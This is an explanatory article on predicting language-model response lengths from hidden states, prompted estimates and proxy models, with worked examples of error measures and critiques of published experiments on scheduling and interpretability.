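# Predicting the length of a language model's response from its hidden states

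## How a language model produces and ends a response

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, it produces a response piece by piece, and for each piece it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Users see only the text, but whoever runs the model can also read the hidden states. Researchers have found that a small predictor fitted to these states can estimate how long a response will be, even before the model has produced any of it.

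Language models are trained to predict only the next piece of text, but interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, want to know how much of a response a model determines in advance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether features of the whole response can already be predicted from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Length suits such a test because a program can count it exactly and the first word of a response rarely reveals it. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, use length as an indirect way to study what they call the commitment question, which is whether a model has committed to a course of action before it responds or changes course as it writes. A successful prediction would not answer that question, because the hidden states may contain information that the model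 never uses.

Serving engineers, who run the software that shares hardware among many users' requests, want to run short requests first, because a server that takes requests in order of arrival leaves short ones waiting behind long ones. When a prompt arrives, the engineers know its length but not the length of the response. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OUTLETS* that response lengths can vary by orders of magnitude even for a single model. When they used predicted lengths to order requests and spread them across machines, the 99th-percentile latency of short requests (the delay that only one in a hundred exceeds) fell by 34.8 percent.

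### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Software first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Researchers measure length in tokens, so the same answer can have different lengths for two models that cut text differently.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe component by component. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. Leaving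 out some rescaling, the vector at a given position after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

This running sum is the hidden state, and the model has one for every layer at every position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

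Attention in these models lets each token's hidden state draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the last position in the prompt is the only one whose state can draw on the whole prompt. The model also uses this state, called the prompt-end state, to produce the first token of the response. It multiplies the final layer's version of the state by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A researcher can use the same vector, or an earlier layer's version of it, to predict the response's length before the response starts.

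### From the prompt to the last token

Serving a request takes two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the response. In the second, called decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. At each step, the software appends the latest token to the text, and the model computes the hidden states at that position and then the probabilities for the next token. The server keeps some intermediate vectors for every token in memory to avoid recomputing them, so a longer response takes up more memory as well as more time.

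The software ends the response when the model produces the end-of-sequence token (EOS). EOS is an ordinary vocabulary entry with its own probability at every step. Bari, Hegde and de Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, describe this token as arriving at an "apriori unknown position".

Responses also commonly end when they reach a cap on the number of tokens. Hugging Face's *Text generation* gives the default cap in the widely used Transformers software library as 20 tokens, unless the model's settings or the user change it. Commercial services report why a response ended. For example, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a response that finished naturally, one that hit the user's token limit and one that filled the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once), as well as codes for events such as a call to an external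 tool.

Nothing in this procedure sets a length in advance. Write q_t for the chance that a response to some prompt ends at step t, provided it has got that far. The chance that its total length T comes out at exactly n tokens, with EOS as the last of them, is then

P(T = n) = (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × … × (1 − q_(n−1)) × q_n.

The length of a response is the step at which the model first produces EOS. The formula contains no target length, and the procedure has no countdown.

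Length can still be predictable. If q_t were one percent at every step, whatever the prompt, responses would average 100 tokens, and no predictor could do better than guessing the same number every time. But one prompt in the experiments of Merzouk and colleagues asks the model to count from 0 to a given number and output nothing else. If the model follows the instruction, its chance of stopping is close to zero until it reaches the number and close to one immediately after, so the prompt almost completely determines the length. Most real prompts fall between these two cases.

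A diffusion language model instead starts with a block of positions and refines all of them together over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a case where the approximate length was settled after the first step. By then the model had marked every position beyond 55 as empty, and the finished response had 50 tokens.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.4 is picked about four times in ten.

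The decoding method affects response length. Suppose that after a complete sentence, EOS has probability 0.4, a paragraph break has 0.35, and other tokens share the remaining 0.25. Greedy decoding always stops there, while sampling stops in 40 percent of runs and otherwise continues, perhaps for another 300 tokens.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and values below one make the already probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Merzouk and colleagues generated their responses at a temperature of 0.7. They drew each token from the 20 most probable, narrowed to the smallest group that together held 80 percent of the probability. Dong and colleagues decoded greedily, so each prompt had a single correct length for their probes to predict. Under sampling, one prompt can produce responses of different lengths, so error figures from the two settings do not measure quite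 the same thing.

### Probes

A probe is a small predictor that takes a model's hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study what individual layers contribute. Early probes in language research mostly predicted categories such as parts of speech, whereas a length probe predicts a number.

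To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on several thousand prompts. For each prompt, the researcher stores the hidden state at the chosen position, lets the model finish its response, and counts the tokens in the response. The researcher then fits the probe to most of these pairs of hidden state and response length, and tests it on the rest. For grade-school maths problems, Merzouk and colleagues used 7,473 prompts for training and 1,319 for evaluation.

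When a response hits the cap, nobody knows how long it would have been. Merzouk and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens and dropped every one that reached the cap, reasoning that counting it as 1,024 tokens long would train the probe to guess too low. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this removed less than half a percent of the responses to the grade-school problems but between 31 and 37.5 percent of the responses to a set of problems that require long reasoning. Wen and colleagues likewise dropped responses above 2,048 tokens. Results obtained this way apply to responses that end on their own within the limit and exclude the longest responses, which strain a server most.

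A linear probe multiplies each component of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted length = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_d·h_d + b.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, a little at a time, to shrink the squared difference between predicted and observed lengths. A nonlinear probe adds an intermediate stage. In the version that Dong and colleagues used, up to 1,024 units each compute a weighted sum of the inputs and replace any negative result with zero, and the probe then takes a weighted sum of their outputs. This lets the probe learn effects that depend on combinations of features. For example, if responses were long only when a prompt asked for both code and an explanation, a nonlinear probe could learn the rule exactly, while a linear probe could only add a fixed amount for each request.

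A more powerful probe is useful to a serving engineer if it lowers the error and adds little time. For an interpretability researcher, it makes the result harder to interpret, because the probe may work out the answer itself from partial information in the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019) demonstrated this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned random labels to words, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising them, and found that popular probes did well on this task too. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the debate over whether probes should be simple, including the argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state contains.

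Linear probes can also memorise their training set. Merzouk and colleagues train theirs on the states of all layers at once, including the embedding. For a model with the dimensions given above, such a probe has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 weights, far more than the 7,473 training prompts, so only its error on prompts it was not fitted to is worth reporting. Even a low error on those prompts shows only that the hidden states contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists inferring "the model uses this" from "the model encodes this" as an inappropriate use of probing.

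### Measuring the error

Five made-up responses of 40, 60, 100, 200 and 600 tokens show how the usual measures behave. The last column of the table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in tokens between predicted and actual length.

| Predictor | A | B | C | D | E | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual length | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 600 | |
| Always the median | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
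| Always the mean | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| A probe | 70 | 50 | 130 | 170 | 400 | 60 |
| Three times the actual length | 120 | 180 | 300 | 600 | 1,800 | 400 |

An MAE of 60 tokens is hard to interpret without the score of a predictor that has no information. The constant-median baseline is such a predictor. It outputs the median length, here 100, for every response, and no other constant has a lower MAE. Raising the guess from 100 to 101 moves it one token closer to two responses (D and E) but one token further from the other three. Lowering it to 99 also moves it closer to two and further from three. The baseline's MAE is 140, so the probe's error is 0.43 of the baseline's. This ratio can be compared between datasets whose typical lengths differ.

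Squared error instead favours predicting the mean, which a single long response can pull far from the median. Merzouk and colleagues train their probes on squared error but score them on MAE, which puts the probes at somewhat of a disadvantage. Their baseline also predicts the median length of the evaluation responses, and no other constant prediction would have a lower MAE. To handle the long tail, Wen and colleagues train on the logarithm of the length, so that an error of 100 tokens counts less on a long response than on a short one.

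Some papers report correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how close predictions and actual lengths come to lying on a straight line. Spearman's does the same for their ranks, and Kendall's compares the number of pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order. The probe in the table scores 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8 on these measures. Its only ordering mistake is ranking A above B. The predictor that triples every length scores a perfect 1 on all three, even though its MAE is 400, far worse than always predicting the median. A high correlation therefore shows that a predictor can tell longer responses from shorter ones, but not that its predicted lengths are accurate. That may be enough for sorting a server's queue.

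When a probe makes a new prediction at every token, its target is the remaining length, r_t = T − t, the number of tokens still to come after position t. The average score then depends on how the positions are weighted. Merzouk and colleagues give every position in the dataset equal weight, while Wen and colleagues average within each response first and then across responses. The five responses above have 1,000 tokens between them, 600 of which belong to E, so E would have 60 percent of the weight if positions counted equally and 20 percent if responses did.

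## Why one prompt has many possible response lengths

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) gave a compressed version of Qwen3-8B the same competition problem several times: find the least odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. In one response, the model reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made a division error, rejected 97 and ended with a wrong answer after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

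All three runs started from the same prompt-end state. The model computes that state from the prompt alone, before the software draws any token at random, so the state cannot contain information about the results of the draws. A probe on this state makes the same prediction for all three responses, so it must be wrong about at least two. At most, the state can encode a probability distribution, meaning how likely each length is for this prompt under these sampling settings.

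### From stopping probabilities to lengths

The distribution follows from the stopping probabilities introduced above, q_t = P(T = t | T ≥ t), which statisticians call the hazard, a term from the study of lifetimes. The earlier formula multiplies the chance of reaching step t by the chance of stopping there:

P(T = t) = q_t × P(T ≥ t), where P(T ≥ t) = (1 − q_1) × … × (1 − q_(t−1)).

*Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to diffusion models, using positions in the block instead of steps.

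Suppose a model can end its response to some prompt only at the end of a paragraph, after 40, 80, 120 or 600 tokens.

| Possible end | Chance of getting that far | Chance of stopping there, having got that far | Chance of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 120 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 600 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.07 |

The median length is 80 tokens. The mean is 115.6, because the 7 percent of responses that run to 600 tokens pull it up.

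In a real model, the chance of stopping also depends on the text so far, so a prompt's q_t is an average over everything the model might have written by step t. This average can fall even when no single run becomes less likely to stop. Suppose half of the runs turn into terse answers, with a 10 percent chance of stopping at every step, and the other half into detailed ones, with a 1 percent chance. The overall chance of stopping at the first step is 5.5 percent. After 50 steps, nearly all the terse answers have ended, and the overall chance has fallen to about 1.1 percent.

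### The best single guess

The median is the best single guess for one prompt's distribution, just as it is for a whole dataset. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, prove this with the same comparison of neighbouring guesses. Raising the guess from a to a + 1 changes the expected absolute error by

P(T ≤ a) − P(T > a) = 2 × P(T ≤ a) − 1.

This is negative when less than half of the probability lies at or below a, and positive when more than half does. In the example, going from 79 to 80 lowers the expected error by 0.4 tokens, and going from 80 to 81 raises it by 0.3. The best guess is therefore 80, with an expected error of 59.6 tokens, compared with 70.3 for guessing the mean.

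No predictor given only this prompt can have an average error below those 59.6 tokens, however much information it has about the model. From here on, "sampling spread" means the average distance between the lengths of a prompt's responses and their median.

### How much lengths vary in practice

Wang and colleagues measured this spread for two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, by generating 16 responses to every prompt at a temperature of 0.8. They used four kinds of prompt: Math (grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset), Coding (short Python tasks), LongSequence (questions about long documents) and Chat (real conversations from the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset). For the typical prompt, the spread ranged from 16 tokens for Llama on Math to 43 for Qwen on LongSequence. As a share of the prompt's median response length, it ranged from 11.5 to 18.2 percent.

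Response lengths vary much more for some prompts than for others. On Chat, one prompt in ten had a spread above 136 tokens with Qwen and above 96 with Llama. For 300 of the roughly 11,600 prompts measured with Qwen, all 16 responses had exactly the same length.

They also ran a few selected prompts 100 times each to look for heavy tails, meaning that the probability of very long responses falls off slowly as length increases. For the six prompts they present as examples, the longest response was between 1.98 and 4.03 times the median length. If lengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of a fifth of the mean, the longest of 100 responses would typically be about 1.5 times the median, so these prompts produced some unusually long responses. Because the six prompts were chosen as examples, they don't show how common such prompts are.

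Two larger studies differ on how widely response lengths vary for a single prompt. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, used Llama-3-8B to generate 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They found very heavy tails: on average across prompts, the standard deviation was 1.09 times the mean, and the 99th-percentile length was almost 11 times the median. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, used Qwen3-32B to generate 200 responses to each of 300 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. For most prompts, the lengths roughly followed a bell curve with a slight right skew, and the standard deviation was typically 0.145 times the mean.

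Zheng and colleagues explain their finding by assuming that early random choices permanently set each run's stopping probability, as with the terse and detailed answers above, and that a certain share of runs have probabilities very close to zero. The chance of exceeding n tokens then falls only as a power of n, which gives the distribution a heavy tail. Shi and colleagues explain theirs by treating a response as a chain of segments, such as sentences or reasoning steps, with a decision about whether to continue after each. If the number of segments roughly follows a bell curve, so does the total length. Both theories come close to assuming their own conclusions, so choosing between them depends on the measurements.

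The measurements at least consistently show that the probability of stopping changes over a response. If it were constant, the standard deviation of the length would be about equal to the mean, and Shi and colleagues calculate that even a predictor that knew the exact mean would be off by about 74 percent of the mean on average. For one of their prompts, whose responses averaged 1,946 tokens, the chance of stopping within the next hundred or so tokens rose from near zero to near one over about 350 tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that the distribution implied by a constant stopping probability fitted only 10.7 percent of their prompts acceptably, while the log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution, fitted 93.1 percent.

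The roughly sevenfold difference between the two groups' standard deviations is harder to explain. The choice of model is not the reason, since Shi and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B and found a standard deviation of about a fifth of the mean. The type of prompt doesn't seem to be enough either, since Wang and colleagues used the same model and chat dataset as Zheng and colleagues, at a slightly higher temperature, and found much less spread for the typical prompt. One difference that may account for part of the gap is that Wang and colleagues put a fixed system prompt (general instructions that precede the user's message) before every request. When they tested its effect with Qwen on 500 coding prompts, it usually shortened the responses and often made their lengths less variable. A figure for sampling spread applies to a particular combination of model, prompts, instructions and sampling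 settings.

### Training on repeated responses

Most length predictors learn from one response per prompt. If that response is one of the 600-token ones in the example, the prompt's label is 600, even though 93 percent of its responses have 120 tokens or fewer. Wang and colleagues instead generate 16 responses to each training prompt. Their method, ProD, has two versions.

Both versions feed the final layer's prompt-end state to a small network with 512 intermediate units, which outputs a probability for each of several ranges of length. ProD-M trains the network to put all its probability on the range that contains the median of the 16 lengths. ProD-D trains it to match the share of the 16 responses in each range, so the network also learns how uncertain the length is. Both versions use the median of the predicted distribution as their single length estimate. The repeated responses are used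 only to make better training labels and a steadier target for testing, so the trained predictor needs only the one hidden state.

Wang and colleagues support the use of medians with a theorem about a simplified problem. In it, a response's length is a weighted sum of the components of the hidden state plus random noise, and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) estimates the weights from the median labels. The noise may have a heavy tail, within limits, but it must be symmetric around zero. With N training prompts and r responses to each, their bound on the prediction error holds with a probability of at least

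1 − δ − 4N × e^(−r/8),

where δ is a small number that one is free to choose. The last term shrinks exponentially as r grows, which is their theoretical case for repeated sampling.

The theorem guarantees nothing at the scale of their own experiments. With 16 responses per prompt, the last term exceeds one for as few as two training prompts, so the stated probability is negative. For the 7,473 training prompts in Math and a δ of 0.05, the theorem would require about 107 responses per prompt. It also assumes symmetric noise, which conflicts with the long right tails that were the reason for preferring medians. Wang and colleagues describe this assumption as a convenience for the proof. The support for using repeated responses therefore comes from the experiments.

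A fair comparison of training labels uses the same test for each. When predictions were scored against the median of 16 test responses, ProD-M's error on Qwen, averaged over the four scenarios, was 66.2 tokens with one training response per prompt and 60.7 with 16. On Llama, the error fell from 48.1 to 45.8. ProD-D's errors were lower still, at 56.8 on Qwen and 44.3 on Llama. Wang and colleagues also report a much larger improvement for ProD-M on Qwen, from 80.9 to 60.7, but they scored the one-response version against single test responses, and that noisier target accounts for most of the drop.

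Generating 16 responses per prompt also takes 16 times as much compute as generating one. When Wang and colleagues kept the total number of training responses fixed, so more responses per prompt meant fewer prompts, the best number of responses per prompt depended on the task. For Qwen on LongSequence, ProD-D had an error of 57.8 tokens with three responses to each of about 1,263 prompts, while ProD-M had an error of 65.4 tokens with one response to each of all 3,789 prompts. On Math, one response to every prompt worked best.

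### Errors against a median and against a single response

The next table gives the average errors in tokens, measured against the median length of 16 test responses, and the average sampling spread. The constant is the median length of the training prompts.

| Scenario | Qwen: constant | Qwen: ProD-D | Qwen: spread | Llama: constant | Llama: ProD-D | Llama: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
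| Math | 59.6 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 32.1 | 19.6 | 20.4 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 31.8 | 25.2 | 37.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| LongSequence | 146.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 95.7 | 37.7 | 56.4 |
| Chat | 264.9 | 113.6 | 56.1 | 213.3 | 93.4 | 45.7 |

ProD-D's error is smaller than the spread in five of the eight cases, including both Math cases. The spread is a lower bound on average error only when predictions are compared with single responses. ProD-D's error is measured against the median of 16 responses, which varies much less than a single response. In the earlier example, a prediction of 80 tokens differs from a single response by 59.6 tokens on average, but it equals the prompt's true median.

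The lowest error a predictor can be expected to reach against the median is the uncertainty of the median itself, since another 16 responses would have a slightly different one. If lengths follow a bell curve, this uncertainty is roughly a third of the spread, or about 10 tokens for Qwen on Math. ProD-D's error of 30.4 tokens therefore leaves room for improvement, even though Wang and colleagues attribute errors at or below the spread mostly to the randomness of decoding. When they scored predictors against single responses, every error was above the spread, and the lowest for Qwen on Math was 47.1 tokens.

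On Chat, ProD-D's error of 113.6 tokens is about twice the spread. Most of this error must come from misjudging which prompts get long responses and which get short ones, because the median removes most of the randomness within a prompt. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the uncertainty of open-ended conversation. There is more to misjudge on Chat because typical lengths vary more between chat prompts than between maths problems, as the constant prediction's large error shows. Relative to the constant prediction, ProD-D does slightly better on Chat, where its error for Qwen is 0.43 times as large, than on Math, where it is 0.51 times as large.

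Merzouk and colleagues scored their Completion Length Probe, a linear probe on the prompt-end state, against single responses, so its error can be compared directly with the spread. They used Llama-3.1-8B to generate ten new responses to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Response lengths differed from the median of all ten by 30.0 tokens on average, which slightly underestimates the spread because each response's own length affects the median. Measuring each response against the median of the other nine gave 34.8 tokens, a slight overestimate because a median of nine is uncertain. The probe's error was 42.3 tokens, or 1.22 to 1.41 times the spread.

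They also calculate how much of the possible improvement over the constant-median baseline the probe achieves. The baseline misses by 58.7 tokens. If a perfect predictor misses by 34.8 tokens, the largest possible improvement is 23.9 tokens, and the probe achieves 16.4 of them, or 69 percent. If a perfect predictor misses by 30.0 tokens instead, the figure falls to 57 percent.

A predictor's error can be close to the floor even when its estimates of prompts' typical lengths are far off. Shi and colleagues put the floor for their ShareGPT prompts at 129.5 tokens, and their best predictor had an error of 168.1. They describe the difference, 38.6 tokens, as an upper limit on the average distance between the predictions and the prompts' true mean lengths. Their inequality makes it a lower limit, because the total error is at most the floor plus that distance. The distance could be much larger.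 If every prompt's response lengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 162 tokens, the average in their test, the predictions would have to be about 130 tokens off to raise the error by 38.6. The error rises by less than the predictions are off because some responses happen to be closer to the wrong prediction than to the true mean.

### Responses that hit the cap

Statisticians call a response that hits the cap right-censored, because only a lower limit on its length is known. Dropping such responses can make length look far easier to predict. If the earlier example had a cap of 500 tokens, dropping the 7 percent of responses that reach it would leave the median at 80 tokens but lower the mean from 115.6 to 79.1 and the spread from 59.6 to 24.9.

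This matters most for OpenThoughts, a set of long reasoning problems on which Merzouk and colleagues dropped roughly a third of the responses. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether hidden states can be used to predict that a response will exceed the length cap. Dropping capped responses can also affect training and test data unequally. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it removed 4.8 percent of the training responses and 14 percent of the test responses.

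A cap on response length distorts the median less than the mean. If fewer than half of a prompt's responses reach the cap, recording those responses as exactly the cap's length doesn't change the median, because the median depends only on the middle of the sorted lengths. A researcher who samples several responses per prompt could therefore still label many prompts correctly, even if some responses reach the cap.

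Jiang and colleagues keep capped responses in the data by directly fitting the stopping probabilities that make the observed responses most likely. A response that finished at step t contributes q_t × P(T ≥ t) to the likelihood, as in the formula above. A response that hit the cap C contributes P(T > C), the chance of passing every step up to the cap, so its eventual length is not needed. They also split the stopping probability into the probability of ending with a correct answer and the probability of ending with a wrong one.

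They applied this to 2,787 competition problems, sampling ten responses per problem from each of ten models. Weaker models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families mostly failed by finishing with a wrong answer, while most of the stronger models more often failed by running out of tokens. Dropping responses that hit the token limit would therefore remove a larger share of those stronger models' failures and distort any comparison with the weaker ones.

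Even this method covers only lengths up to the cap. Estimating how far a response would have run beyond it requires assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution, and the estimate depends heavily on that shape. Under the bell curves of Shi and colleagues, few responses would run much longer than the rest, whereas under the log-t distribution that Zheng and colleagues prefer, the mean length without a cap is infinite.

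## Predicting length without reading the model's hidden states

The hidden state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so a predictor that reads the prompt's text and has learned from examples how the model responds could in principle match any probe on that state. A probe works if it beats a constant guess, but to show that the hidden state helps, it has to beat a predictor trained on the same prompts without access to that state.

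A comparison between predictors that read hidden states and predictors that don't has to use the same model, prompts and sampling settings for both. Shi and colleagues describe a predictor design whose error was about 80 tokens on a benchmark of long texts with Qwen2.5-7B, but more than 150 on ShareGPT with Qwen3-32B.

### Asking the model for an estimate

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how long its response will be. *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2023) calls this Perception in Advance. The method adds an instruction to each prompt telling the model to write an estimate of its word count on the first line and then respond. On 175 instructions from the Alpaca collection of short tasks, GPT-4's estimates were off by 22 words on average, Claude's by 37 and ChatGPT's by 51.

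These errors make the models look better at predicting length than they are, because each model writes its estimate first and can then fit its response to it. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared the estimates with responses to the original prompts, without the added instruction. GPT-4's error rose to 100 words, Claude's to 63 and ChatGPT's to 89. GPT-4 fell from first to fourth among the seven models, so much of its apparent accuracy probably came from fitting its response to the estimate. Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, had nearly the same error in both tests (123 and 122 words), which suggests that its estimate had little effect on what it wrote. It sometimes wrote only the estimate and no response.

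Dong and colleagues compared stated estimates with probes on the same models, using prompts from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. In separate runs, they asked chat models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens. They gave base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, a few examples with the lengths filled in. The base models' estimates were about as good as chance or worse. The chat models did only slightly better, and the probes did far better than either. Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more about their coming responses than they can explicitly access.

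The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Dong and colleagues fitted each probe to 60 percent of the labelled data and searched for the best layer and probe size, while the chat models had no training on the task and no examples of their own response lengths. The chat models also had to answer in tokens, although Zheng and colleagues had found that models estimate word counts more reliably. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, and therefore the hidden state at its end, and the model never writes the response in that run. The test shows that models not trained for this task report their response lengths badly, but not whether they could use the information in their hidden states if they had learned to report it.

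### Training a model to state a length

Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B to predict response length. For each of 10,000 Alpaca prompts, they generated four responses, one greedily and three at a temperature of 1.0. They took the longest, rounded its length up to a multiple of 50 tokens, and trained the model to output only that number. They chose the longest because their scheduler has to redo any response that exceeds its predicted length, so guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged.

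On 10,000 other Alpaca prompts, training reduced the average error from 193 tokens to 63 and raised the share of estimates within 100 tokens from 59 to 81 percent. A small network trained on Vicuna's pooled hidden states had an error of 73 tokens. These results suggest that a model's trained estimates can be more accurate than a hidden-state predictor, although pooling may lose information that a probe on the best single position and layer would keep. The trained estimates were much less accurate on 429 prompts from real users, where training reduced the error from 358 tokens to 139.

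Vicuna may have improved by learning which prompts get long answers, as any other text predictor would, so the improvement doesn't show that it had learned to report something about its own coming response. If a model had special access to its own response, it should learn to predict its own lengths better than another model trained on the same labels would.

Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test, fine-tuning three models to predict Vicuna's response lengths through a special length token. The error was 92 tokens for GPT-2, 84 for Vicuna, and 81 for LLaMA-7B, the model from which Vicuna was made. Vicuna was therefore no better than LLaMA at predicting its own response lengths.

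The small networks trained on pooled hidden states seem to show the opposite, with an error of 73 tokens for Vicuna's states and 127 for both GPT-2's and LLaMA's. But the GPT-2 and LLaMA networks also had identical shares of predictions within 50 tokens (35 percent) and within 100 tokens (53 percent). Two such different models are very unlikely to match on all three figures unless both networks ended up outputting nearly the same constant. If so, their training failed, and the comparison is little evidence of what the states contain. A constant guess would then have an error of roughly 127 tokens, lower than the 193 for Vicuna's untrained estimates.

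*MAPS* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Vicuna-7B to state the length of the longest response that language models in general would give to a prompt, rather than the length of its own response. Each training target was the length of the longest response from several Llama and Qwen models at several temperatures. The error on Alpaca was 56 tokens, compared with 63 for the method of Zheng and colleagues. This difference is weak evidence of an improvement, because the figures listed for the older method are identical to those published in 2023 and may not come from a new run. Still, a model trained to state other models' response lengths was about as accurate as one trained to state its own.

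Zhang and colleagues' estimates were too low for 64 percent of requests, even with the longest responses as training targets. To correct this, they recorded how far each response to the 500 most recently completed requests had overrun its estimate, counting zero if it had not. They then added roughly the 90th percentile of these overruns to each new estimate. If new requests resemble recent ones, at least 90 percent of responses should be no longer than the corrected estimate. In their test, 9 percent exceeded it.

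### Proxy predictors

A proxy predictor is a separate, smaller model that predicts the response's length from the prompt's text. It has its own hidden states but doesn't use those of the responding model, so it also works when engineers have access only to that model's text.

*S3* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) predicts the length of each response to decide how much memory to reserve for it. It uses DistilBERT, a text classifier with 66 million parameters, fine-tuned to sort prompts into ten equally wide ranges of response length. The classifier chose the right range for 98.61 percent of Alpaca questions, 77.13 percent of questions from Google's Natural Questions and 65.6 percent of texts from the Pile, a broad collection of writing. Each prediction took 3.7 milliseconds.

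Jin and colleagues compare these figures with the 10 percent that random guessing would score, which is too easy a baseline because the ranges have equal widths and the answers are spread unevenly among them. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens, each range would cover about 205 tokens. If 95 percent of answers were shorter than that, always choosing the first range would be right 95 percent of the time. The labels were also the lengths of the answers in the datasets, not of responses from the models being served. Zhang and colleagues trained DistilBERT in the same way on 10,000 Alpaca prompts and used the top of the predicted range as the estimate. The average error was 71 tokens, and only 64 percent of estimates were within 100 tokens of the actual length.

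In *Efficient Interactive LLM Serving with Proxy Model-based Sequence Length Prediction*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2024) used real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains responses from 25 models. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a larger relative of DistilBERT, to predict the length itself. Training on absolute error worked better than training on squared error or predicting a category. When the model's predictions were sorted into five length categories, 61.5 percent were in the right category, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The average prediction took 7.6 milliseconds, while the average response took 9.8 seconds.

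The 61.5 percent applies only to responses shorter than 512 tokens. Qiu and colleagues removed the rest because some of the longer ones in the dataset had been cut off at random, and they also removed empty responses. Before this filtering, their best design scored 42 percent. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so they kept only the last 512 tokens of longer conversations. This could remove an instruction near the start that determined the length of the response.

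Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank*, predict only the order of the lengths. Learning to rank, a technique from search engines, trains a model to give each item a score such that sorting by score gives the right order. In one common version, the scores s_A and s_B of two prompts determine the predicted chance that A gets the longer response:

P(A longer than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

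If A's score is two points higher than B's, the predicted chance that A's response is longer is 88 percent. Training raises this chance for pairs in which A's response was longer and lowers it for the others. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves the predicted chances unchanged, so the scores don't give actual lengths. An engineer can use them to sort a queue but not to decide how much memory to reserve.

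Qiu and colleagues considered a model that takes two prompts and predicts which will get the longer response. Placing a new request in a sorted queue of 1,000 would take about ten runs of the model, and it improved average completion times by only about 3 percent over serving requests in order of arrival. A ranking model can learn from pairs and still score each new prompt in a single run. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) returned to learning from pairs and reports delays close to those of a scheduler that is given every length in advance.

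### Comparisons on the same data

In 2026, Wen and colleagues tested hidden-state predictors, proxies and prompted estimates on the same prompts. Their hidden-state predictor is a small nonlinear network that takes the responding model's hidden states as input. One proxy is a BERT model that predicts the length as a number, and the other is OPT, a small language model that predicts a length category. The table gives the average error, in tokens, of predictions made before the response starts.

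| Model | Prompts | Mean length (standard deviation) | Hidden states | BERT | OPT | Prompted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | ShareGPT | 324.4 (268.9) | 109.5 | 128.6 | 130.6 | 204.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Alpaca | 237.6 (198.3) | 56.9 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 132.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | LMSYS | 246.6 (276.8) | 73.6 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 171.8 |
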